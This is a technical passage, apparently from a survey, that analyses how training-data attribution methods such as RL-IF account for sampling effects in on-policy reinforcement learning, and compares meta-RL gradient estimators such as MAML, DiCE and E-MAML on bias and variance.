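Their framework assumes a fixed dataset, so it leaves out a source of randomness in on-policy training, where the rollouts also vary from run to run. An occurrence changes how they vary. One could define the distribution from $Q^\varepsilon(c\mid h)$ in the same way and compare the spread of final targets under the changed and the original learner. The policy ratios can be applied to any function of the final target, so they could be used to estimate the whole distribution as well as its mean. An occurrence could then count as influential if it made a habit less predictable, even if it did not make the habit more common on average. There is little evidence on how large such effects are. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* reports that no known evaluation of attribution in reinforcement learning shows how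 results vary across random seeds and repeated draws of rollouts.

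## Can a score-function term capture the shift in later rollouts?

The score-function identity can estimate how a small policy change alters averages over later rollouts, using only the rollouts at hand. RL-IF, Liu and colleagues' method, adds such an estimate to unrolled differentiation in every round after the occurrence. Their earlier workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), measured only the optimization effect.

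### Two derivatives for every later step

Let $\theta_{t,j}$ be the parameters after gradient step $j$ of round $t$. A round starts at $\theta_{t,0}$, the policy that fills the buffer, and ends $M$ steps later at $\theta_{t,M}$, where the next round starts. Parameters enter each step in two places. The current parameters $\theta$ determine the gradient of each record, and the sampling parameters $\phi=\theta_{t,0}$ determine how often each record turns up. Averaged over everything the policy could have sampled, the step is

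$$F_t(\theta,\phi)=\theta-\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t(\cdot\mid\phi)}\big[\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\big],$$

where $P_t(x\mid\phi)$ is the probability of collecting record $x$ with a policy whose parameters are $\phi$. Differentiating with respect to each argument gives two Jacobians:

$$A=\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial\theta}=I-\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\ell(\theta,x)\big],\qquad B=\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial\phi}=-\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\,\nabla_\phi\log P_t(x\mid\phi)^\top\big].$$

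$A$ is the step factor from ordinary unrolling. $B$ is the score-function identity with the loss gradient as $g$. Applying $B$ to a shift means taking the dot product of each record's score with the shift, then summing the loss gradients weighted by these dot products. If the dot product is 0.08, the changed policy collects that record about 8% more often, so the record's loss gradient gets about 8% more weight in the average.

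The learner has one buffer and not the whole distribution, so Liu and colleagues replace both averages with averages over the minibatch that the learner used. The shift then follows

$$\delta_{t,j}=B_{t,j}\,\delta_{t,0}+A_{t,j}\,\delta_{t,j-1}.$$

Every step in a round uses the buffer collected at the start of that round, so the shift at that point appears in every step. The occurrence's own round has no $B$ term because the policy filled that round's buffer before the learner used the occurrence.

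Suppose a later round has two steps, a single parameter, $A=0.9$ and $B=0.05$. A shift of 1 becomes 0.95 after the first step and $0.9\times0.95+0.05=0.905$ after the second. Without the sampling term it would be 0.81. In general a round multiplies the shift by a single matrix,

$$C_t=A_{t,M}\cdots A_{t,1}+\sum_{q=1}^{M}A_{t,M}\cdots A_{t,q+1}\,B_{t,q},$$

and the influence of an occurrence passes through one such matrix for each later round.

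### Going backward with two vectors

As with a fixed dataset, one backward pass can score all occurrences. Besides the vector $u$, which measures the target's sensitivity to the parameters, the pass needs a vector $w$ to collect the sampling terms of the current round. It starts with $u=\nabla f(\theta_{T,M})$ and takes the rounds from last to first. At the end of each round it sets $w$ to zero, and then, for each step from last to first, it does the following:

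1. Score every record in the minibatch as $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t,j-1},x)$.
2. Add $B_{t,j}^\top u$ to $w$.
3. Replace $u$ by $A_{t,j}u$.

When the backward pass reaches the start of the round, it replaces $u$ with $u+w$ and moves to the previous round. In the two-step example, with a final gradient of 1, $u$ falls to 0.9 and then 0.81 while $w$ grows to 0.05 and then 0.095, so their sum is again 0.905. Adding $w$ any earlier would treat a round's records as if they had changed the buffer they came from.

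The pass never constructs the matrix $B$. Multiplying it out gives

$$B_{t,j}^\top u=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x}\big(u\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t,j-1},x)\big)\,\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_{t,0}),$$

and the coefficient of each score function is the influence score from item 1. The score functions belong to the starting policy, so a record has the same one in every pass over the buffer. Adding up the round therefore gives

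$$w=-\sum_x \mathcal I_t(x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_{t,0}),$$

where $\mathcal I_t(x)$ is the total of the scores that record $x$ received in round $t$. This has the form of a policy gradient, with the record's effect on the final target in place of its reward. The minus sign is there because influence measures what happens when a record gets less weight.

### Two halves of one Hessian

For the plain policy gradient with one update per round, $A$ and $B$ have a simple sum. Treat a whole rollout with total reward $R$ as one record, with loss $-R\log P_\theta(x)$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return. Then

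$$A=I+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla^2\log P_\theta\big],\qquad B=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log P_\theta\,\nabla\log P_\theta^\top\big].$$

Because $\nabla^2P/P=\nabla^2\log P+\nabla\log P\,\nabla\log P^\top$, they add up to

$$A+B=I+\eta\,\nabla^2J(\theta).$$

On average, the learner follows the gradient of the expected return, so a shift in its parameters should grow or shrink according to the Hessian of the return. $A$ supplies one part of that Hessian and $B$ supplies the rest. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) credits this expansion of the Hessian to Baxter and Bartlett and to Kakade, who published it in 2001.

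For the two-action policy at $p=0.2$, the expected return has a second derivative of 0.096. The score is 0.8 for the rewarded action and −0.2 for the other, and the second derivative of the log-probability is $-p(1-p)=-0.16$ for both.

With raw rewards, only the rewarded action contributes. The part from the current parameters is $0.2\times(-0.16)=-0.032$, and the part from the sampling policy is $0.2\times0.8^2=0.128$. With a baseline of 0.2, the advantages are 0.8 and −0.2. Their expected value is zero, so the first part is zero, and the second is $0.2\times0.8\times0.64-0.8\times0.2\times0.04=0.096$.

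With PPO's unclipped ratio $\pi_\theta(a)/\pi_\phi(a)$, averaging over actions sampled from $\pi_\phi$ cancels the denominator and leaves $\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\hat A(a)$, which does not contain $\phi$. The whole 0.096 therefore comes through the current parameters $\theta$ rather than the sampling policy.

| Loss | Half from current parameters | Half from sampling policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
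| Log-probability times reward | −0.032 | 0.128 | 0.096 |
| Log-probability times (reward − 0.2) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Unclipped PPO ratio times (reward − 0.2) | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 |

An example shows the difference between the last two rows. Suppose an earlier change leaves the learner with a logit 0.1 higher, so that it enters the round with $p=0.2165$. The original learner's expected push on the logit is $0.16\eta$. If the changed learner collects its own buffer, the paying action turns up about 8% more often and the push becomes $0.1696\eta$, whichever loss it uses. If it trains on the original buffer, the plain loss with a baseline still gives exactly $0.16\eta$, because nothing in that buffer reflects the change. The ratio gives the paying action about 8% more weight, so the push is $0.1696\eta$, the same as with a fresh buffer.

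The size of the sampling effect is therefore defined only for a particular loss. Under one loss, all of a shift's growth can belong to the optimization effect, while under another with the same expected first step, all of it can belong to the sampling effect. The choice of loss may matter little for training. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) removed the ratio as a weight in GRPO, keeping it only for clipping, and found a negligible effect on stability and slightly worse scaling. An attribution method that replays fixed buffers could still give quite different scores for the two versions of GRPO.

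The zero in the middle row is not peculiar to two actions. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* shows that the Hessian simplifies whenever the curvature of the log-policy is the same for every action. That curvature then multiplies the average advantage, which is zero under an exact baseline. A softmax layer, which turns a language model's outputs into token probabilities, has this property. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the curvature of the last layer, and its dependence on the outputs has the form

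$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,(e e^\top-F)\big],$$

where $e$ is the score with respect to the outputs and $F$ is a matrix that depends on the token probabilities but not on the token drawn. With advantages that average to zero in each state, the $F$ part drops out. For the plain loss, all the last layer's curvature is then sampling effect. In the layers below, the curvature of the log-policy does depend on the token, so the optimization effect need not vanish.

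### An effect counted twice

Liu and colleagues train with the PPO ratio and a KL penalty. In their derivation, $\phi$ appears only in the distribution from which the learner draws records. But the denominator of the ratio is also a function of $\phi$, and the score-function identity holds only if $g$ does not depend on the parameters being varied. When it does, the derivative has a second term:

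$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid\phi)}[g_\phi(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[g_\phi\,\nabla_\phi\log P^\top\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial g_\phi}{\partial\phi}\Big].$$

With the unclipped ratio, $g_\phi$ is proportional to $1/\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$, so its derivative is $-g_\phi\,\nabla\log\pi_\phi^\top$. With a single state, this derivative cancels the score-function term for every record.

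The printed recursion keeps only the first term. In the one-state example, $A$ already accounts for the full 0.096, and the printed $B$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\hat A\,(\nabla\log\pi)^2]$, another 0.096, for a total of 0.192. For the learner whose logit is 0.1 higher, the recursion predicts an extra push of $0.0192\eta$, but the real one is $0.0096\eta$. With this baseline, the printed recursion doubles the curvature at any $p$, so it also makes a shift shrink too fast when the true curvature is negative.

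This is a hand calculation with one state and exact averages, based on the equations in the first version of *RL-IF*. Liu and colleagues do not discuss the point, and their released code may treat the old probabilities differently. The term can go missing because of the usual convention, stated in *Li²SAO* (2026), which develops a method for asynchronous reinforcement learning, of holding the sampling policy's probabilities fixed while differentiating. This is correct for a training gradient, because the buffer already exists, but wrong for finding what the gradient would have been if a slightly different policy had filled the buffer. To get the complete derivative, software has to recompute the stored probabilities as functions of the round's starting parameters.

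The KL penalty also depends on the sampling policy. Under replay, it pulls the changed learner back towards the original learner's policy. Under recollection, the changed learner collects its own rollouts, so the penalty is centred on its own starting point and no longer pulls against the shift. In the one-state example, the pull under replay contributes $-0.16\beta$ at the first step of a round, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. With $\beta=5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps of the penalty alone would leave 43% of a shift under replay and all of it under recollection.

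Whether the printed $B$ removes the pull depends on how the software estimates the KL divergence from sampled actions. In their control experiments, Liu and colleagues use $(r-1)-\log r$, where $r$ is the ratio. Its gradient is zero for every record at $r=1$, so it adds nothing to the printed $B$ and the pull stays. The printed total is then $0.192-0.16\beta$. They set $\beta$ to 0 on FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game, and to 1 and 5 on HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated robots that learn to run. In the one-state example, these values would give 0.192, 0.032 and −0.608. The true value is 0.096 in each case, so at $\beta=5$ a growing shift would appear to shrink.

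For their language model, Liu and colleagues instead estimate the divergence by $-\log r$, whose gradients are not zero for individual records. In the one-state example, the printed $B$ then cancels the pull exactly, provided the penalty's reference policy is the one that sampled the round. The example shows that two standard estimates of the same penalty can make the recursion give different answers, but its figures do not predict the size of the error for the robots, whose policies have many states and parameters.

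### What an action's own score leaves out

With one state, the score of a record is the score of its action. In a longer rollout, $P_t(x\mid\phi)$ also depends on how the policy reached the state and on what it did afterwards. An implementation that uses only $\nabla\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$, the easiest part to compute, leaves out both dependencies.

Suppose a policy chooses twice between "go" and "stop", using the same parameter both times, and receives a reward of 1 only if it goes twice. Let $p$ be the probability of "go" at each choice. The expected return is $p^2$, and its second derivative with respect to the parameter is 0.125 at $p=0.5$. The only rewarded rollout has probability 0.25, and each of its actions has a score of 0.5 and a log-probability with second derivative −0.25. The second derivatives of the log-probabilities contribute $0.25\times(-0.25-0.25)=-0.125$, and the squared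 scores contribute $0.25\times(0.25+0.25)=0.125$, so they cancel. The entire 0.125 comes from the product of the two actions' scores, which contributes $0.25\times0.5\times0.5=0.0625$ in each of the two orders.

The two orders capture different effects that the action's own score misses. Pairing the second record's gradient with the first action's score accounts for *state visitation*, since a policy that is more likely to go reaches the second choice more often with a reward still available. Pairing the first record's gradient with the second action's score accounts for the *advantage*, since going at the first choice is worth more when the policy is likely to go again. *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (2026) calls these the interaction terms. It writes them as products of the action's score with the gradient of $Q$, the expected reward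 after an action, and adds them to the per-action halves from the previous example.

With the PPO ratio, both per-action halves belong to $A$, so the interaction terms make up the whole sampling effect. In the go-stop example with exact advantages, the printed $B$ with action scores is zero because "go" and "stop" have opposite advantages and equal squared scores. $A$ contributes no curvature either. RL-IF with action scores would therefore predict that the shift neither grows nor shrinks, although the true curvature is 0.125. It misses the whole effect here, though it counts the effect twice in the one-state case.

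The learner can compute the part of the shift due to state visitation from probabilities it already stores. Siboni (2026) notes in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* that PPO and GRPO correct for the change in action probabilities but drop the ratio of how often the new and old policies visit each state. In text generation, only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, so for every sampled response this ratio equals the product of the earlier tokens' policy ratios. The state's score is the derivative of the log of that product, which is the sum of the earlier tokens' scores. For a robot arm, many movements can end in the same joint positions, so the sum over one movement is a correct estimate only on average.

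How much the dropped ratio matters depends on how far the policy has moved. Siboni measured this with sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of four, where only the last token determined the reward. When the new policy was far from the old one, at a KL divergence of about 0.33, the expected gradient of PPO's unclipped objective had a cosine of only 0.20 with the true gradient. At the start of a round, with exact advantages, the dropped ratio does not affect PPO's training gradient. But it still affects how that gradient would respond to a different sampling policy, as the go-stop example shows, so attribution needs the ratio even at the start of a round.

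For language models, Hu and colleagues treat a whole response as one record. This includes both interaction terms, because the response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. GRPO requires a larger unit because it normalises rewards within a group, so the derivative must pair each answer's gradient with the scores of all the answers to that question.

A sum of action scores doesn't capture changes in the value function, or *critic*. The learner trains the critic on earlier rollouts, so changing an occurrence changes the critic's later predictions and therefore the advantages stored in later buffers. Suppose the predicted value of one state rises by 0.1, and the learner uses one-step advantages with $\gamma=0.99$. The advantages of actions taken in that state fall by 0.1, and those of actions that lead into it rise by 0.099, even if the rollouts are identical. RL-IF treats stored advantages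 as constants. Including the critic's effect requires differentiating the advantages with respect to the critic's parameters at the start of the round.

Clipping causes separate problems. As Siboni notes, reweighting a record on the flat part of the clipped loss has no effect. A shift can also carry a record across the corner, where its gradient drops from full size to zero. A single record's derivative misses this, because a small enough shift does not reach the corner unless the ratio is exactly 1.2. Across the whole buffer, however, some records do cross. If 10,000 records have ratios spread evenly from 0.7 to 1.3, raising every ratio by 0.001 takes about 17 of them past 1.2, and those with positive advantages lose their entire gradient. The number of crossings is proportional to the shift, so they contribute to the derivative of the average gradient, but summing the records' own derivatives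 leaves them out. The KL penalty avoids this problem.

The last omission arises when the environment reacts to the policy in ways the log does not record. $P_t$ then has another factor whose score is unknown, and $B$ leaves it out. Rege showed that logged data do not suffice in this case.

A less obvious version of the problem arises when a run carries something besides the policy from round to round, such as a reward model that the trainer refits to the logged responses. The logged data are still sufficient, but RL-IF's recursion does not handle this case because it carries forward only the shift in the trained parameters. If the changed policy's responses in round two alter the reward model that scores round three, the recursion has to track the shift in the reward model too. For a run that uses Adam, it also has to track the shift in the optimizer's running averages. Liu and colleagues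 list their assumption of plain SGD among the method's limitations.

### The error of the first-order recursion

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the recursion can be from the true change in the final parameters:

$$\big\|\tilde\theta_{T,M}-\theta_{T,M}-\delta_{T,M}\big\|\le\frac{c\,G^2\,(L_H+\bar\Lambda S+G L_P)}{\bar\Lambda^3\,M^2b^2},\qquad \bar\Lambda=\Lambda+GS.$$

Here $\tilde\theta_{T,M}$ are the final parameters after deleting the occurrence, $G$ bounds the loss gradient of a record and $\Lambda$ its Hessian, and $L_H$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. $S$ and $L_P$ bound the score of the sampling distribution and the score's own derivative. The constant $c$ is $4e^6$, about 1,600. The theorem also requires small learning rates. For an occurrence in round $k$ it assumes

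$$M\bar\Lambda\,\eta_t\le\frac{1}{T-k}$$

in every round from $k$ on, which limits the total amount of learning after the occurrence.

The proof compares the two shifts one step at a time. The recursion keeps the part of each update that is linear in the shift and drops a remainder proportional to the shift's square. The limit on learning rates keeps the shift and the accumulated remainders from growing by more than a fixed factor. The shift is then at most $e^2G/(\bar\Lambda Mb)$, so the limit on the error is smaller than the limit on the shift by a factor of order $1/(Mb)$. With 320 steps of 64 records, that factor is about 1% times $G(L_H+\bar\Lambda S+GL_P)/\bar\Lambda^2$, a combination of the bounds that nobody has measured for these policies.

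The theorem's limit on learning rates is hard to meet. On Ant, Liu and colleagues measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 2,400, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and 20 passes over each buffer. Even with one gradient step per pass, $M\Lambda\eta$ would be 4.8, and the theorem allows at most 1 for an effect that lasts one further round. On FrozenLake the eigenvalue is only 1.3, but the learning rate is 0.005, so ten passes over 2,048 records in minibatches of 64 would give a product of 2.1. The theorem therefore does not apply on Ant, and probably not on FrozenLake, though the recursion may still be accurate there.

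The theorem also can't be used to detect the double counting. Its counterfactual learner samples from a changed distribution but evaluates the same loss on each record, so the old probabilities in the ratio don't change. The recursion is accurate to first order for that learner, but a real PPO learner would store new probabilities with its new rollouts.

Finally, the proof uses the average update in each step, regardless of which records the learner draws. The draw matters in the two-round bandit from the previous section, where the learner enters round two with $p=1/2$ and a learning rate of 2. A rewarded pull of either arm gives $A=-1$ and $B=2$, and an unrewarded pull gives $A=1$ and $B=0$. Both pairs preserve the shift in the logit, so the recursion would give exactly the recollection influence if the target were the final logit. But the target is the final $p$, which hardly responds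 to the logit after a rewarded pull because $p$ is then 0.982 or 0.018. The recursion gives +0.019 for each of those outcomes and +0.275 for the unrewarded pull, an average of 0.032.

The recollection influence was 0.247, so the recursion's estimate has the right sign, unlike replay's, but is about an eighth of the right size. Most of the true effect is a greater chance that $p$ ends near 1 instead of near 0. The recursion treats that greater chance as a small shift in the logit and evaluates it at one end or the other, where it barely changes $p$. With a learning rate of 0.1 in round two, no single pull moves $p$ far, and the recursion and recollection both give 0.272.

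## How biased and how noisy are estimators of that shift?

The sampling effect came up in meta-reinforcement learning several years before it did in data attribution. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy to adapt quickly to a new task. On each task, the agent collects a few rollouts, takes a policy-gradient step on them and then acts with the adapted parameters. To improve the starting parameters, the trainer needs the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the adapted policy's return with respect to them. The starting parameters affect the step both as the point it starts from and by determining which rollouts the agent samples. A shift at the start of a PPO round affects that round in the same two ways, so every estimator of the meta-gradient can also carry a shift through one round.

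### What each estimator keeps

Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) in 2017. As defined in the paper, its step follows the exact gradient of the expected return $J$, so the derivative of the step is $I+\eta\nabla^2J$, which contains both halves of the Hessian. The original code instead differentiated a surrogate loss, the log-probability times the reward, twice. The first differentiation gives the correct policy gradient, but the second treats the sampled rollouts as fixed. *ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that this drops the sampling half completely. For the one-state policy with raw rewards, the code's curvature averages −0.032, while the true value is 0.096. MAML's code therefore unintentionally estimated what attribution papers call the optimization effect.

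Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, restored the missing credit with a method called E-MAML. They applied the score-function identity to the rollouts used in the adaptation step, multiplying the scores of those rollouts by the adapted policy's return. This treats the update as part of an unknown environment, with the early rollouts as actions and the later return as their reward. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had derived the same kind of estimator in 2017.

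Applied to attribution, the E-MAML idea gives an estimate of the recollection influence from one history $h$ and one continuation $c$:

$$I_{\text{rep}}(h,c)+\big(f(\theta_T)-b\big)\sum_{t}\delta_{t}\cdot\nabla\log P_t(D_t\mid\theta_{t,0}).$$

Here $D_t$ is the whole buffer of a later round, $\delta_t$ is the learner's shift at the start of that round under replay, per unit of extra weight on the occurrence, and $b$ is any constant. In the two-round bandit with $b=0$, the three possible continuations give estimates of 0.520, −0.029 and 0. Their probability-weighted average is 0.247, which is the exact recollection influence, whereas RL-IF's recursion gave 0.032. Setting $b$ to 0.524, the average final $p$, changes the estimates to 0.232, 0.259 and 0.288, which have the same average and much less spread.

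Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML on Krazy World, a grid game whose rules change from task to task, and on mazes. E-MAML learned faster than MAML on Krazy World but reached about the same final reward, and it did better on the mazes. They thought the extra term encouraged exploration but left the question open. Implementations of E-MAML divide the extra term by the number of rollouts, which the derivation does not justify, so these results are weak evidence about the unbiased estimator.

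Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, fixed the problem inside the differentiation software. Their MagicBox operator multiplies each reward by

$$\square(x)=\exp\big(\log P_\theta(x)-\bot\log P_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $\bot$ tells the software to treat what follows as a constant. The value of the expression is always 1, because the two terms are equal, but its derivative is the score function. Differentiating it again produces the squared score and the second derivative of the log-probability. For the rewarded action of the one-state policy, the first derivative is 0.8 and the second is $0.8^2-0.16=0.48$. The surrogate loss gives 0.8 and −0.16. Averaged over both actions, the second derivatives are 0.096 and −0.032.

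One can also use the operator to avoid the double counting in RL-IF's printed recursion, by multiplying each record's loss by $\square$ under the round's starting policy $\phi$ and recomputing the old probability in PPO's ratio as a function of $\phi$. The product is then $\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_\phi}\cdot\frac{\pi_\phi}{\bot\pi_\phi}$, and $\phi$ cancels, as it should with one state and no clipping.

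Foerster and colleagues tested DiCE on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect and the exact derivatives are available. With 100,000 samples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the true gradient and 0.97 with the true Hessian. They then used DiCE for opponent shaping, in which one player differentiates through the other's learning step to find how its own behaviour changes what the opponent learns. The earlier method, LOLA, approximated a single learning step and needed batches of about 4,000. With batches of 64, LOLA did not learn stably, but the DiCE version learned cooperative strategies and could look several learning steps ahead.

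DiCE is still noisy for long rollouts because it pairs each action's score with the scores of all earlier actions. The low-variance curvature estimator from Rothfuss and colleagues, part of the ProMP algorithm, drops these pairs and keeps each action's own squared score and log-probability curvature. RL-IF also omits the pairs when it uses only an action's own score.

Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019) made the choice gradual in *Loaded DiCE*. They replaced raw returns with advantages and multiplied the scores of earlier actions by a factor $\lambda$ for each step back in time, so $\lambda=0$ drops the interactions and $\lambda=1$ keeps them all. The table shows the average curvature each estimator would give for the one-state policy and the go-stop policy, which earns a reward only if it chooses "go" twice.

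| Estimator | What it keeps | One state (true value 0.096) | Go-stop (true value 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order MAML | No second derivatives | 0 | 0 |
| MAML's original code | Log-probability curvature | −0.032 | −0.125 |
| ProMP's curvature | The above and each action's squared score | 0.096 | 0 |
| Loaded DiCE | The above and discounted interactions | 0.096 | $0.125\lambda$ |
| DiCE | Everything | 0.096 | 0.125 |

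More complete estimators did not always train better policies. Rothfuss and colleagues found that DiCE's noise led to poor learning. On two simulated-cheetah tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that $\lambda=1$ was too noisy, while a small non-zero $\lambda$ sped up learning on one of them with little change in final performance. In a 2-D navigation task in *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), MAML and E-MAML learned quickly at first but became unstable, and DiCE generally did worse than the others. ProMP and first-order MAML ended slightly below the paper's own estimator, a compromise between bias and variance. These comparisons measure the return of trained policies, so they show which errors still allow good training, but not which estimator is closest to the true derivative.

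### Expected updates and sampled updates

All the estimators in the table target the Hessian of the expected return. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that this is the wrong quantity to estimate for a learner that updates on samples.

If the learner followed the exact expected gradient, the adapted parameters $\theta'$ would be a deterministic function of $\theta$, so there would be no rollout probability to differentiate. $\nabla^2J$ would already include the effect of the sampling policy. Leaving out the *sampling correction*, the term that E-MAML added, would therefore introduce no error.

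A real learner takes its step on a batch $D$ of $N$ rollouts, and $\theta'$ depends on both $\theta$ and $D$. The derivative of the average return after the step is then

$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[(I+\eta H_D)\nabla J(\theta')+J(\theta')\,\nabla\log P(D\mid\theta)\Big],\qquad H_D=\frac1N\sum_{x\in D}R(x)\nabla^2\log P_\theta(x).$$

$H_D$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch the learner used, so it contains only the log-probability curvature. The correction $J(\theta')\nabla\log P(D\mid\theta)$ accounts for the change in the probability of the batch, and the estimate is biased without it. Replacing $H_D$ with a DiCE estimate adds squared scores that don't belong in $H_D$, and Vuorio and colleagues conclude that this always adds bias. If the correction is also included, the estimate counts the sampling effect twice. In the one-state policy, the curvature would then be $-0.032+0.128+0.128=0.224$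 instead of 0.096.

If the correction is absent, however, the squared scores can stand in for it. Tang (2021), in *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, shows how. Replace $J(\theta')$ in the correction by a first-order expansion around the average update. The constant part multiplies scores that average to zero, so one can drop it. The linear part gives

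$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{x\in D}R(x)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(x)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(x)^\top\,\nabla J(\theta'),$$

the squared scores of DiCE. The expansion ignores the rest, which causes a bias of order $1/\sqrt N$. Tang concludes that most earlier estimators were variants of this linearised form, although several of them claimed to be unbiased.

The sampling term $B$ of Liu and colleagues is also a linearised correction. It is correct on average for a learner that takes expected updates. For a learner that updates on sampled rollouts, it is an approximation that improves as each update becomes smaller or averages over more rollouts. This explains why the recursion fell so far short in the two-round bandit, where the learner took a large step on a single pull. Vuorio and colleagues' objection therefore matters most for small batches and large steps, and Tang's result explains why the term can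 still be worth using.

### The bias-variance study

Vuorio and colleagues tested these points on two problems. In the first, an agent learned to choose among 30 slot-machine arms with random payoffs, using 29 plain policy-gradient updates on ten pulls each. The meta-learner tuned one learning rate for the first eight updates and another for the remaining 21 to maximise the agent's average reward over the whole run. With only two learning rates to tune, the researchers could compute the true meta-gradient by finite differences, changing each rate slightly and averaging over many runs.

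They started from nine pairs of learning rates and averaged each meta-gradient over 1,000 parallel runs. The finite-difference gradient and the estimator with the sampling correction led to the same local optimum, while the uncorrected estimator and DiCE led away from it. So with ten pulls per update, the squared scores did not adequately replace the correction.

They next measured bias and variance at 25 points around an optimum, in runs of 79 updates. They varied the window, which is the number of updates the derivative went back through, and multiplied the correction by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 (not the $\lambda$ of Loaded DiCE). Only the estimator with the full correction and no truncation was unbiased, and its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the uncorrected estimator with a window of one update. Part of that gap comes from scale, because the uncorrected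 gradient was about a tenth as long as the true one. Longer windows and larger $\lambda$ usually reduced the bias. But when the window is short, the correction is itself biased, and at some points giving it more weight increased the total bias. For the same reduction in bias, lengthening the window generally added less variance than raising $\lambda$ did.

In training with truncated windows, a larger $\lambda$ still eventually led to better learning rates. The second problem was a 5-by-5 grid where an agent looks for one of two objects, whose rewards swap every 6,400 steps. The meta-learner trained a small network to set how strongly the agent explores. The correction seemed to help with short windows, but with longer ones it made learning very slow, so the biased estimator did better. The length of the window mattered more than the correction. This comparison is weak evidence about accuracy,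 because it used three random seeds per setting and the swapping rewards mean that no unbiased estimator exists for this problem.

### How the noise grows

In the one-state policy, the variance comes from the squared-score term, which is 0.64 when the policy picks the rewarded action, with probability 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The term's average is 0.128 and its standard deviation is 0.256, twice the average. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the average therefore takes about $(2/0.1)^2=400$ rollouts.

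The number of rollouts in a round has opposite effects on the two kinds of estimator. Take one update with a learning rate of 0.1 and let the target be the final logit, which starts at −1.39. The sampling effect of a unit shift is then $0.1\times0.128=0.0128$, and a single estimate of it has these standard deviations:

| Rollouts in the round | Whole-buffer score | Whole-buffer score, average outcome subtracted | Squared scores |
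|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| 10,000 | 55 | 0.018 | 0.00026 |

The whole-buffer score, which E-MAML uses, adds up one score per rollout, so it grows with the square root of the number of rollouts. This is Tang's result that the variance of the unbiased estimator grows in proportion to $N$. Subtracting the average outcome removes most of the noise, but the rest does not shrink with more rollouts, because the outcome varies less from run to run while the sum of scores varies more, and the two changes cancel. The error stays at about 1.4 times the quantity being estimated. The squared scores pair each rollout's score only with that rollout's own gradient and then average over rollouts, so their noise does shrink.

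In Tang's experiment on a one-dimensional problem, the unbiased estimator performed better when $N$ was small, and the linearised one performed better when $N$ was large. On larger meta-learning tasks, the linearised estimator performed better every time.

Longer rollouts make each term harder to estimate. Suppose the one-state policy makes $T$ separate choices per rollout, each with its own reward and no effect on the others. The true curvature is then $0.096T$. The next table gives the number of rollouts needed to estimate it to within 10%.

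| Choices per rollout | Whole-rollout score and total reward | Exact advantages, all earlier actions | Exact advantages, no interaction terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 225 | 225 |
| 10 | 12,600 | 890 | 23 |
| 100 | 321,000 | 6,200 | 3 |

Dropping the interaction terms adds no bias here, because the choices do not interact. For the go-stop policy, dropping them gives an average of zero instead of 0.125. An investigator who doesn't know whether actions interact has to either risk a bias of that kind or use a thousand times as many rollouts. Language models that receive one reward per response are closest to the case in the first column. Subtracting the average reward, which is roughly what GRPO does with its group mean, lowers the figure for 100 choices to about 45,000.

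Noise also builds up over rounds, since the whole-buffer score adds the scores of every later buffer. For a change of finite size, the policy ratios in Rege's recollection formula can become very noisy. If the changed learner's logit is 0.1 higher and each round has 2,048 records, the product of ratios averages 1, with a standard deviation of 5.6 after one round and about 35 million after ten. If the logit is only 0.01 higher, the standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.62. A single occurrence usually causes a much smaller shift, which keeps its ratios near 1 but makes its effect on the target correspondingly small. In the linearised recursion, noise from separate rounds partly averages out, while bias can add up in one direction.

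### Reducing the noise

**Baselines** reduce the noise with the least computation. Because the vector $w$ in RL-IF's backward pass has the form of a policy gradient, one can subtract the average influence of the round's records from each score. In the one-state policy, this reduces the number of rollouts needed from 400 to 225.

A baseline fitted to the wrong data causes bias, though. Vuorio and colleagues point out that a value function trained on earlier buffers depends on those buffers, so its product with their scores no longer averages to zero. For example, suppose the baseline for the return after an update is the average reward of the buffer used in that update. In the one-state policy, its product with the whole-buffer score averages 0.16, however large the buffer. At a learning rate of 0.1, the true correction to the return is about 0.002, so the bias is almost eighty times as large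 as the correction. In a small maze, Vuorio and colleagues confirmed that standard advantage estimates reduced the variance of the corrected meta-gradient but biased it.

**Truncation** limits how many scores enter the sum, but like Rege's window of a few rounds it misses effects that build up slowly.

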